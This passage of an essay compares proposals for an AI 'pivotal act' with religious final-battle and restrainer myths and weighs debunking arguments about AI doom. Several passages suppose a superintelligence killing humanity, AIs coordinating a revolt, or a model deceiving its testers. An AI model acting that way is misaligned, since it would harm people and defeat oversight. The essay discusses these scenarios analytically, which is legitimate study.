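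An attempt at joint control had already failed by then. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan at the United Nations for an international authority over atomic energy, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two sides never agreed. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was not signed until 1968. It has slowed the spread a good deal, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

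The case only partly supports Critch's argument. The monopoly did make Stalin hurry, but he was reacting to the bomb and its use on Japan, and he had started long before Russell's proposals could have influenced him. If that is typical, a leading AI laboratory that sincerely renounced pivotal acts might not calm its rivals much, because they would still see what it could do. The case counts more clearly against the view that a threat from the leader would settle the conflict. Russell misread how Stalin would respond, and the monopoly gave the United States much less power than it seemed to.

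Russell was also wrong that the only choices were war and submission. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with each other's bombs for forty-two years, until the Soviet Union broke up. But this is only one case, and some luck was involved. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended in nuclear war, the survivors might have thought Russell's 1948 advice was the wisest anyone gave.

The years after 1949 can't show what would happen with AGI, because nuclear peace depended on leaders who wanted to stay alive and whose weapons had no aims of their own. Yudkowsky fears that a developer will kill everyone by accident, and a threat of retaliation does little to prevent an accident. A superintelligence might also give its owner the decisive power that fifty atomic bombs did not. In that case a pivotal act would be more likely to succeed than Russell's threat, and rivals who saw it coming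 would have more reason to attack first.

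## How closely does a pivotal act resemble a final battle?

Bertrand Russell hoped in 1948 that one ultimatum, made while only the West had the bomb, would remove the danger of nuclear war for good. People who propose a pivotal act hope for something similar with AI. Their proposals most resemble the religious texts in that a single event decides the outcome, with lasting effect. The other four features fit less well. The table covers the kind of act the idea is known for, in which one laboratory's AI stops every other AGI project. The line about a billion years comes from the standard definition of the term, and the other quotations are Yudkowsky's.

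| Feature | Passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two moral sides | A future without human values "will contain almost nothing of worth" | Partial: one side is good, the other indifferent |
| One decisive encounter | The first AGI must do "some single very large thing" | Match, though nobody need fight |
| An enemy who cannot be bargained with | Superintelligences would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity" | Partial: true of the AI, not of rival developers |
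| A permanent result | "a large positive difference a billion years later" | Match |
| A foretold victory | The dangers are ones "we are not on course to solve" | Mismatch |
| A set role for human beings | "No rescuer hath the rescuer" | Mismatch: people have to do God's part |

A milder act would match less. Enhancing human intelligence, for example, might have a lasting result but wouldn't involve an encounter with anyone.

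### One event, for good

Yudkowsky's pivotal act is a decisive event, as a final battle is. He says it must be "strong enough to flip the gameboard" and must happen while very few people have AGI. But it is less clearly an encounter between enemies. Gog arrives with a coalition, and the beast in Revelation gathers the kings of the earth. If a pivotal act succeeds, the misaligned superintelligence never exists, and the act destroys a lot of computer equipment instead. If it fails, there is still no battle. Yudkowsky imagines an AI secretly filling people's bloodstreams with microscopic machines, after which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". Revelation's armies don't get to fight either, so the lack of combat doesn't weaken the resemblance.

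Pivotal acts and final battles both have lasting results, partly by definition. Nobody would call an act pivotal if its effects wore off, or a battle final if the war started again. But a pivotal act can leave the outcome open, since Yudkowsky's fifty researchers might still fail. After Ohrmazd drives Ahriman out of the world, by contrast, nobody has to work out how to keep him out.

### An enemy without malice

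Yudkowsky's best-known description of a dangerous AI, from 2008, is that it "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but people are made of atoms that it could use for something else. He doesn't usually describe rival developers as wicked either. In 2022, his usual example of one was Facebook's AI laboratory, which he expected to destroy the world six months after a more careful laboratory held back. He complained that the people running Facebook's laboratory disdained talk of safety.

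Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* traces this picture to a general mistrust of the universe. Like other atheists, deep atheists in Carlsmith's sense don't believe in a good God, but they also don't expect nature or intelligence to be good. Intelligence helps a mind get what it wants, but on this view it can't determine what the mind wants. Humans care about friendship and love because of how they evolved, and a machine with a different history might care about neither, however intelligent it was. Most of the aims it could have would be pointless from a human point of view, neither good nor evil.

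*Notes on deep atheism* (Nielsen, 2025) describes deep atheism as a belief that reality is "fundamentally hostile or indifferent" to human flourishing. Whether it is hostile or indifferent matters a good deal for a comparison with the final battle. Carlsmith mentions that the Christian writers David Bentley Hart and C. S. Lewis blamed demons for suffering that no human being could have caused, such as that of deer burned in forest fires millions of years ago. In the Zoroastrian books, Ahriman is to blame for such suffering. Yudkowsky blames nobody. After his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, he wrote that he did "not believe the universe to be evil", though he would have called the death evil "if any sentient mind had committed such an act".

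That condition causes a problem when the enemy is an AI. Unlike a forest fire, a superintelligence might be sentient, and it would certainly understand what it was doing. Carlsmith expects such systems to know people better than their friends or therapists do. By the test Yudkowsky applied to his brother's death, a sentient AI that knowingly killed everyone for their atoms would have done something evil, whether or not it hated them. Most people would call a man wicked if he poisoned a town to get its land, even if he had nothing against the residents. Yudkowsky was writing about God and the universe and might not accept the extension to machines, but an indifferent AI that understands its victims is much closer to being wicked than a virus is.

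A final battle may not need a malicious enemy, since people also talk of fighting things that have no malice. Carlsmith defends this way of talking, and gives cancer and smallpox as examples of enemies that it is right to destroy. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that losing his brother had shown him "the face of the enemy", meaning death. In Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, Harry realises that dementors, which suck out souls, are shadows of death, and destroys one while thinking that "someday the human species will end you". Here, unusually for him, Yudkowsky foretells a victory. The Bible also describes death as an enemy that will be defeated. Paul calls it "the last enemy" in his first letter to the Corinthians, and in Revelation Death itself is thrown into the lake of fire after Satan.

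Still, the enemy's malice in the dualist texts makes its defeat a punishment and choosing a side a test of character, which indifference couldn't do. Alignment researchers don't want to punish a machine for making paperclips. They would much rather give it good values in the first place, which nobody in the War Scroll considers doing for Belial. An enemy without malice, such as smallpox, also has no cause for people to join. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, and the United States became one of the campaign's main supporters during the Cold War. The last natural case was in 1977. That victory has lasted so far, but it came from years of vaccination and case tracing, without a decisive encounter. AI is a harder problem because, unlike smallpox, it offers large rewards to whoever keeps developing it.

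In this respect, a misaligned AI is more like the sea monster of the combat myth than like Belial. The apocalyptic writers gave the monster a moral meaning that Yudkowsky mostly leaves out of his account of AI.

### Who is on which side?

Even an indifferent AI might be impossible to bargain with. *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay in Carlsmith's series that *The technology of liberalism* quotes, explains that in Yudkowsky's scenario, only power and ethics can make anyone respect a boundary, and the AIs have all the power and no ethics. They would gain nothing by keeping a promise to people who couldn't enforce it. Yudkowsky thinks several superintelligences with different aims could still make deals among themselves, because they could check each other's code, which humans couldn't do. Unlike the ancient enemy, who refuses terms because of what he is, the AI has no use for terms with humans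 because they are too weak to enforce them.

Rival developers are different, since they can accept inspections or stop. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty is an offer to exactly these people.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that fear of AI is prejudice against an out-group, and he is willing to call it "hate". He argues that AIs will end up fairly like us because companies will train them to fill human jobs, and that laws will restrain them as they restrain people. He adds that even without AI, our descendants may have values that would horrify us, so fearing machines more than descendants is just partiality. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that "not all fear is hatred", and that laws may not hold if AIs have most of the power. He finds the point about descendants harder to dismiss, because anyone who wants to ensure that the future has good values may have to control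 future people as well as machines.

A commenter on that essay drew out another part of Hanson's case, that AIs needn't form a single side. Clever people could gang up on everybody else, but they don't, because they have little in common except being clever. An AI planning a revolt would also have to tell other AIs about it, and any of them might report it. Another reader answered that this assumes many of the AIs are already reliably aligned. If they aren't, a world full of competing AIs might be no better for humans than a united army. Nobody can yet settle this, but if the commenter is right, there is no equivalent of the Sons of Darkness, and some of the machines would be on the human side.

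In Yudkowsky's story, as in Alexander's, the good side also wants extreme control over the universe, and this worries Carlsmith. He also thinks that calling the AI a mindless optimiser makes it too easy to forget that it might be able to suffer. The description makes the danger feel like "being killed by a factory". Carlsmith wants people to be able to see the same AI as both "enemy and fellow-creature", and he opens the series with "malice towards none", which Abraham Lincoln said in the last weeks of a war he fully intended to win.

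### No promise of victory

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to survive, so people should work on helping it die with slightly more dignity. He could call the post an April Fools' joke, but not the list of 43 reasons for despair that he published two months later.

Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on what researchers don't know and how little time he thinks they have. He would have to give it up if either changed, so it isn't a prophecy of defeat. He has said that if a textbook from a hundred years in the future turned up today, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. The nearest mythical parallel is probably Norse. In the poems about Ragnarök, the gods know they will lose their last battle, and Odin prepares for it anyway. But a green earth rises from the sea afterwards,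 and Yudkowsky expects no such renewal.

The War Scroll's soldiers can lose three engagements and still win the war, because God has already decided the seventh. Yudkowsky thinks there is only one critical try, with nobody to step in if it fails. Carlsmith quotes a verse in which Yudkowsky says that the rescuer has no rescuer, "no mother and no father, only nothingness above", and reads it as a call to take responsibility, since nobody else will.

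In Revelation, fire from heaven destroys the last army while the saints wait inside their city. God has both the power and the goodness. A pivotal act splits God's role between a machine, which supplies the power, and its makers, who have to supply the goodness and choose the moment. The power could therefore be used without the goodness, and preventing that is a central problem in AI research.

A pivotal act also differs from a final battle in how people get their roles. The witnesses in Revelation and the soldiers at Qumran learn their duties from God or his priests, and everyone in the community has a duty. In a pivotal act, a few dozen people at one company might choose the role for themselves, and everyone else might not hear about it until it was over.

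### Time to think

The religious texts end in a world without death or evil. The AI literature has similar hopes, but a pivotal act would only make it possible to pursue them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a state that might come first, which he calls "existential security": the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. He defines an existential catastrophe as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by killing everyone or by trapping the survivors in a permanently terrible world.

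Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If the risk were one in six in every century, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, and its chance over ten thousand years would be practically zero. Even a much smaller risk would eventually lead to catastrophe if it never fell. But if the risk started at one in six and halved every century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be about 70%. On this account, no single victory can make humanity secure, because people have to keep reducing the risk.

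A pivotal act would also address only part of the danger. Ord put the risk from AI at about one in ten, which leaves roughly 7% from engineered diseases, nuclear war and everything else, if the risks are independent. An AI powerful enough to stop every AGI project might also help with those, but that would be a further task.

Ord proposes that once humanity is reasonably safe, it should begin a "long reflection", a period of perhaps centuries in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. Ordinary life would go on, but decisions such as whether to redesign human nature or what to do with the rest of the galaxy would wait. Unlike John's vision in Revelation, which ends by describing the final future, Ord's plan gives people time to debate what that future should be.

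Hanson has called the long reflection a crazy idea. He argues that ordinary life constantly produces irreversible changes, so preventing them would take a very strong world government, which might never agree that the reflection was over. Ord doesn't want to stop every change, but somebody would have to decide which changes were too big to allow and enforce that decision everywhere.

A pivotal act that halts AGI resembles the thousand years that Satan spends in chains in Revelation. The danger still exists but can't reach anybody, and the arrangement is temporary. However, God has fixed the date of Satan's release, while people who had halted AGI could in theory wait until they knew how to build it safely.

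### Holding back the end

Such a pause suggests a different biblical comparison. The second letter to the Thessalonians reassures Christians who fear that the last day has already come. It tells them that a "man of lawlessness" must first appear, who will sit in the temple and claim to be God. Something is holding him back for now. When it is out of the way he will come, and Christ will destroy him with the breath of his mouth. The Greek word for what holds him back is *katechon*, the restrainer. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro points out in Le Grand Continent that it occurs only twice in the Bible, in adjoining verses of this letter. It is a "what" in the first verse and a "who" in the second. The writer tells his readers that they already know what he means, but later readers have had to guess. Tertullian thought it was the Roman Empire, while Augustine admitted that he did not know.

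The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, based a theory of politics on the restrainer. He reasoned that politics has a religious purpose if somebody has to hold back the end of history, whereas there seems little point in building or defending states if God is about to end it. In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), he gave that purpose to the medieval Christian emperors. He thought one should be able to name a restrainer for every period since Christ.

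The restrainer resembles a pivotal act more closely than the final battle does in several ways. He prevents something without conquering anyone or bringing paradise, and an ordinary human institution can fill the role. His success isn't guaranteed, or at least not for long.

But the restrainer must eventually fail, because the lawless one has to come before Christ can return. A measure that only postponed disaster wouldn't count as pivotal. The restrainer also acts continuously, while Yudkowsky has in mind a single large act. The treaty he and Soares propose would keep inspectors in data centres for as long as necessary, so it resembles the restrainer more than burning the world's GPUs once would. The fifty fast-thinking researchers don't resemble the restrainer at all, since they hold nobody back.

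Early Christians had reason for mixed feelings about the restrainer, because whatever delayed the lawless one also delayed Christ's return. Anyone who halts AI has a similar problem. When his brother died, Yudkowsky counted 55 million deaths a year, about one every half second, and wrote of "the price of half a second". If a safe superintelligence could have prevented those deaths, a ten-year halt would mean about 550 million more deaths at that rate. Yudkowsky favours a halt anyway, because he thinks the superintelligence people would actually build would kill everyone.

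### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that the people trying to hold back disaster are preparing the way for the Antichrist. Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago.

Thiel explained his reasoning to Peter Robinson in October 2024, in *Part II* of their Hoover Institution conversation about ancient prophecies. He starts with two old novels about the Antichrist, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charming man takes over the world, but neither author explains very well why anyone lets him. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supply the missing explanation, because people who believe the alternative is the end of the world will accept a government that promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to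 the Thessalonians. The Antichrist would therefore come to power by constantly talking about Armageddon. Thiel says such a government would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere" to stop dangerous AI.

His main evidence is Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues that some inventions might be so destructive that only very effective policing and global governance could protect civilisation from them. But Bostrom also warns that the same powers could help a tyrant.

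Thiel became more specific in four private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him naming Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries but is now "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel had once given money to Yudkowsky's cause, according to the headline of Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI matters so much to him because he fears a stagnant world state and thinks AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation.

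Thiel took the lectures to Paris and Rome in early 2026. That July, he and Sam Wolfe published an essay in the religious journal First Things that describes the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about ethics and global coordination. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that the legionnaires in this scheme are naive people who don't know whom they are serving and are building institutions that somebody worse will take over. So Thiel's enemy also lacks obvious malice, at least among the lower ranks.

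Thiel has a good argument here that doesn't depend on the Antichrist. He told Robinson that nobody could escape a world authority or check it. Scott Alexander and Carlsmith have much the same worry when they ask whether a gardener for the universe might turn out to be Stalin. But Thiel misdescribes the people he accuses. Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology and would like to speed up others, including ways to make people more intelligent. His treaty would leave governments in place, although a country that refused to join and was bombed might well see little difference between the treaty and a world authority.

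In Thelot's version of the story, superintelligence is the Antichrist and the researcher who makes it safe stands in for God. Thiel reverses the usual roles by making that researcher a soldier of the Antichrist. A follower of Schmitt could call the same person the restrainer. All three can quote scripture, and the texts don't settle which of them is right, because 2 Thessalonians never names the restrainer. The choice depends on whether the speaker fears extinction or tyranny more.

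Thiel even gives both roles to one country, calling the United States "the natural candidate for Katechon and Antichrist" because it leads both the movement towards a world state and the resistance to it. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* points out that the restrainer becomes a kind of double of the Antichrist in Thiel's account. The practical reason is the one Christiano gave about laboratories, that whoever can stop everyone else can probably rule them. Calling such a laboratory a rescuer or a tyrant beforehand wouldn't predict what it would do.

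The names affect how people treat each other. Lichtenberg argues that Thiel closes the debate by turning a disagreement about policy into a cosmic one, because nobody can discuss the details of a law in good faith with people cast as the Antichrist's soldiers. A critic in The Week's *Religion* column warns that compromise with such people starts to look like "complicity". Thiel has given some support to this fear. In San Francisco he spoke warmly of anti-communism during the Cold War, when "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". Lichtenberg also points out that the theory suits Thiel's investments well, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it.

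Thiel says he chose the religious language to keep people from settling for either Antichrist or Armageddon. After 1945, campaigners for world government offered a choice between "one world or none", which makes one world sound like the only sane answer. He told Robinson that "Antichrist or Armageddon" is the same choice, but that it encourages people to look for a third way because both options sound terrible. That is a sensible use of an apocalyptic phrase, but he hasn't said much about what the third way would be, and in San Francisco he declined to give his audience a formula. By the autumn of 2026 he was mostly attacking one side. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he told audiences in Nashville that Barack Obama and the pope had taken up AI to make themselves popular, and that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the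 people who work on it.

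## Does the resemblance give a reason to doubt the warnings?

When Thiel says that effective altruism has "brainwashed" people who work on AI, he is explaining why they believe in the danger. He could be right and the danger could still be real. People who compare AI warnings with religion often treat three complaints as one: that the warnings are false because they look religious, that people believe them for bad reasons, and that their religious form makes people act badly. The third complaint could be correct even if every warning is true.

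### Where an idea comes from

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. It is a mistake because people can arrive at true beliefs in odd ways. In 1931, Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who later named the theory the "Big Bang", disliked it partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The theory did resemble Genesis, and in 1951 Pope Pius XII welcomed it as support for the doctrine of creation. But most astronomers were persuaded by faint radiation left over from the early universe, which Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected in 1964 and which would have been there whatever Lemaître's religion.

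In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan finds parallels with AI in medieval theology as well as scripture. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God who could do anything to matter or minds, and they distinguished what God could do from what he had chosen to do. Moynihan compares this distinction to the difference between an unaligned superintelligence and an aligned one. He still thinks AI may threaten humanity's survival.

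To explain how both can be true, Moynihan cites a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949, Karl Löwith claimed that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology in disguise, and so could not legitimately be presented as rational. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had come to believe in progress because the promised end kept failing to arrive, which left them free to see history as their own work. But Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer to every question, including what history was for, and they came to expect the idea of progress to provide that answer. On Blumenberg's account, people can stretch a sound idea to answer questions that religion used to answer.

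In the case of AI, Moynihan thinks the stretched part is the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence will bring history to a perfect and permanent end. He admits to some stretching of his own in his 2020 book about the idea of human extinction. He regards the fear of extinction as modern. In an apocalypse, justice triumphs, but after extinction the universe continues without anyone who cares about justice.

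The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports a recent British debate on the same question. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, asked why people keep describing the future of AI as either salvation or annihilation. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, answered that dismissing the danger as a myth would be a mistake, and said politicians had failed for a decade to take warnings about AI seriously. The two don't really contradict each other, since Singler was talking about how people describe the risk and Croft about whether it exists.

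### The debunking argument

The complaint that people believe the warnings for bad reasons is harder to answer. Philosophers call its strongest version a debunking argument. A thermometer stuck at 20°C is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it, because it always shows the same number. Similarly, if something would make people believe in a danger whether or not the danger existed, their belief is no evidence that it does.

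Stories of a final battle have gripped people for more than two thousand years, but no such battle has taken place. If warnings about AI spread because they have the same appeal, their popularity is little evidence that they are true. Experts may be affected too. Much of the case that AI could cause human extinction depends on judgement, for example about how fast an intelligence explosion would go or how governments would react. Where there is little data, experts may find a step plausible because it fits the story. People moved by the story may also be more likely to go into AI safety, so a count of worried specialists would partly be a count of people who already found it compelling.

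Money could have a similar effect. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that investors and technology companies sustain belief in AGI with promises about a future so distant and vague that hardly anyone can check them. He calls this "deep hype". Fear can sustain this belief as well as hope can, since a company that warns its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. But he overstates how hard the claims are to check. By 2026, readers could go through Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons for despair and find that some had held up better than others.

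A debunking argument can weaken the evidence that a story's spread provides, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4. An alarming story about it would spread with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it weren't. The story is twice as likely to spread if the danger is real, so seeing it spread doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Now suppose the story's resemblance to a final battle makes it so appealing that it would have spread with probability 0.7 even without any danger. Seeing it spread then multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and the 20% becomes 22%.

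| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Effect on the odds | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story spreads without any special appeal | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 2 | 33% |
| The story spreads with the help of the motif | 0.8 | 0.7 | × 1.14 | 22% |
| An AI deceives its testers | 0.6 | 0.2 | × 3 | 43% |

The last row is direct technical evidence. It triples the odds however appealing the story is, because a story's appeal doesn't change what a program did in a test. A model might act treacherously because it was trained on stories about treacherous machines, but the treachery would still be real. Someone who ignored the story's popularity would still raise their estimate from 20% to 43%.

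The technical evidence is reliable only if the story hasn't influenced how researchers gather it. If people who expect treachery run a hundred tests and publish only the one that frightened them, a frightening result becomes likely even when there is no danger, and the 0.2 in the table should be much higher. Sceptics can check for this selection by repeating the tests.

A debunking argument of this kind can return the odds that the danger is real to where they started, but it can't lower them further unless alarming stories spread better when the danger is imaginary. The same argument applies to disbelief. People who sell AI, or who would find the danger unbearable to think about, have reasons to dismiss it whether or not it is real, so the popularity of dismissing it is also weak evidence.

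### More than two hundred failed predictions

Another reason for suspicion is the record of past predictions that the world would end. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. In the United States, followers of the Baptist preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, a date they calculated from the Book of Daniel.

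If every prediction had the same chance of coming true, then after 200 failures, a simple rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would put the next one's chance at 1 in 202. That is lower than most people who worry about AI would give, but it isn't negligible, because a 1 in 202 chance of losing eight billion people means an average of about 40 million deaths.

These predictions are probably not all of the same kind. The Millerites got their date from scripture, so their mistake is weak evidence about a forecast based on how machines behave. The record also depends on which predictions are counted. In June 1940, Winston Churchill told Parliament that the survival of Christian civilisation depended on the coming Battle of Britain, and that if Britain failed, the whole world would sink into "a new Dark Age". His language was close to that of a final battle, and the threat from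 Hitler was real. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so a list of such predictions will contain only failures, however great the danger has been.

The record of AI forecasts is more relevant, and it compares badly with climate science. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked seventeen old projections of global warming and found that ten closely matched what happened. In AI, by contrast, James Lighthill's 1973 report for a British research council found widespread disappointment among people who had entered the field with high hopes. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a much-publicised attempt to build intelligent computers, spent about $850 million and ended quietly in 1992.

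People who warn about AI don't have a tested model like the ones climate scientists use. But the early failed predictions were mostly enthusiasts' promises that intelligent machines would arrive soon. In recent years, many forecasters have instead predicted too late a date and have had to move it earlier. Because the field has been wrong in both directions, there is good reason to be uncertain but little reason to feel safe.

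The LessWrong commenter who wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" held a broader version of this suspicion. He challenged the others to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years, and he thought the concept replaced a messy problem with a tidy one that was harder to solve. His critic replied that general rules about "heroism" or "phase transitions" don't help if AGI is the exception.

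The commenter said this misrepresented him, because he had claimed only that heroic changes are *mostly* not how people make complex systems safer. He expected profit and other ordinary forces to produce much of the improvement in AI safety, perhaps without any event that looked important at the time. For example, an AI that does what its users want is easier to sell.

Both had a point. A rule with few exceptions is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but only evidence about a particular case can show whether it is an exception. One exception was the asteroid that killed off all the dinosaurs but the birds 66 million years ago, though that was not a deliberate act. Saying that AI is new isn't enough, because the Millerites also thought their own time was unlike any other. The argument that AI is an exception has to rest on steps that someone who dislikes the story can check. The rule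 is also a better objection to heroic remedies than to warnings of danger, since a complex system can fail without any decisive moment.

### Warnings without a battle

Jan Kulveit complained that talk of pivotal acts drew attention to sudden and dramatic interventions. The warning he wrote with five co-authors, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), involves no sudden event. It starts from the fact that institutions treat people tolerably well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of the work, they need people less. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and some oil-rich governments are already in a similar position.

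Nobody has to plan this. Each company that replaces its staff is responding to competition, and each government that allows it is trying to keep up with other countries. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that grow rich from AI can influence the law, and the new laws may let them replace people faster. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions that keep them alive, and might eventually die out, even if no AI ever attacks them or secretly plans to.

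Of the six features of a final battle, this warning clearly has only the permanent result. It is an especially useful test because Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch describes a similar process with a monster and a champion, neither of which appears in the version by Kulveit and his co-authors. The battle in Alexander's version is therefore a storytelling choice, and removing it leaves the danger much the same.

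Accidents and misuse make up another large group of warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates them from the fear that an AI will pursue aims of its own. It cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and used it to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known one. A terrorist who made one would be a wicked enemy, but there could always be another terrorist, so sensible defences, such as checking orders for dangerous genetic material, have to continue indefinitely. Accidents involve no such enemy, because nobody intends them.

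Critics who look for a final battle choose texts that are likely to contain one. Geraci used popular books by two writers who predicted a machine future, and Torres wrote about people who welcome the replacement of humanity. Those choices were reasonable for their purposes, but their findings may not apply to a chemist's warning about nerve agents.

### How common is the story?

Nobody appears to have counted final-battle stories in writing about AI, but several systematic studies have counted similar things. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and checked whether these presented it as a competition, as killer robots, as the end of work or as an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common frame, with 1,702 occurrences. But only 2.6% of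 the articles mentioning AI used any of the four frames, and many of the rest were ordinary business news.

Even the figure for competition includes much that has nothing to do with good and evil. Imbrie and colleagues searched for words such as "arms race", "rivalry" and "battle" close to a mention of AI, so a "battle for talent" between two companies counted. These articles mentioned Google more often than any other organisation. But a search for set phrases misses articles that describe a race in other words, and the study ends two years before ChatGPT came out.

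*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harms or risks from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) dealt with harm to society, such as lost jobs and political deception. Only 7.24% dealt with existential risk, a category that included human extinction, misaligned AI and a loss of control leading to war. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the articles, and it put about 15% of the 1,060 harms checked in a plainly wrong category.

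In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), looked at six countries in more detail. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 31% of the articles about AI's harms in the United States and 39% in Australia, with the other four countries in between. American outlets on the political right covered misuse most. Some accused the government of trying to "make AI woke", while outlets on the left worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Such stories have two moral sides, but they describe ordinary party politics, which no one expects to end for good.

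*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It identifies three main debates: how people should build AI, whether an AI is a tool or something more like a mind, and how people should use AI, especially whether to speed up or slow down. The debate over speed has two camps, but people can disagree about it without thinking the other camp is evil.

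The comparison with a final battle fits only a small part of newspaper coverage of AI, but a larger part of what some influential people have written, including OpenAI's founders and Aschenbrenner. A newspaper count gives a business report the same weight as an essay that officials read, so the small share in the news doesn't measure the influence of the final-battle story.

### Do race stories change minds?

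The complaint that the warnings' form makes people act badly has the most support when the story has a human enemy, because fear of a rival's victory can make developers less careful. It is less clear how much these stories change what the public wants.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted a security official who wanted America to invest heavily and stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would cause a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

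Only the article with Musk's warning made a clear difference, reducing agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27%. The call to stay ahead had little effect. On average, people weakly supported both military investment and cooperation with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). These results are some evidence against the idea that a patriotic story easily makes the public more warlike. But all participants, including those who saw no article, had already read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment can't show the effect of the idea of a race by itself.

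Critics also fear that dramatic warnings distract people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues trace this argument through several critics, including a *Nature* editorial that also said talk of doom encourages countries to race and helps technology companies attract investment. They found no evidence that talk of doom had caused the investment boom, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports, stories about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Governments and research funders, who have limited time and money, might still neglect one problem for the other.

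None of these experiments compared a warning told as a final battle with a plain version of the same warning. That comparison would test the complaint most directly, and it wouldn't be hard to run.

American voters don't seem to feel they are in a race they must win no matter what. In an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

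The story may matter more among decision-makers. CSET's *Mainframes* examined who used the language of competition to urge Americans to act, and found that they most often came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this language has reduced international agreements to statements of principle. Surveys of the public can't show whether the officials and executives who talk this way believe what they say, or how differently they would act if they didn't.
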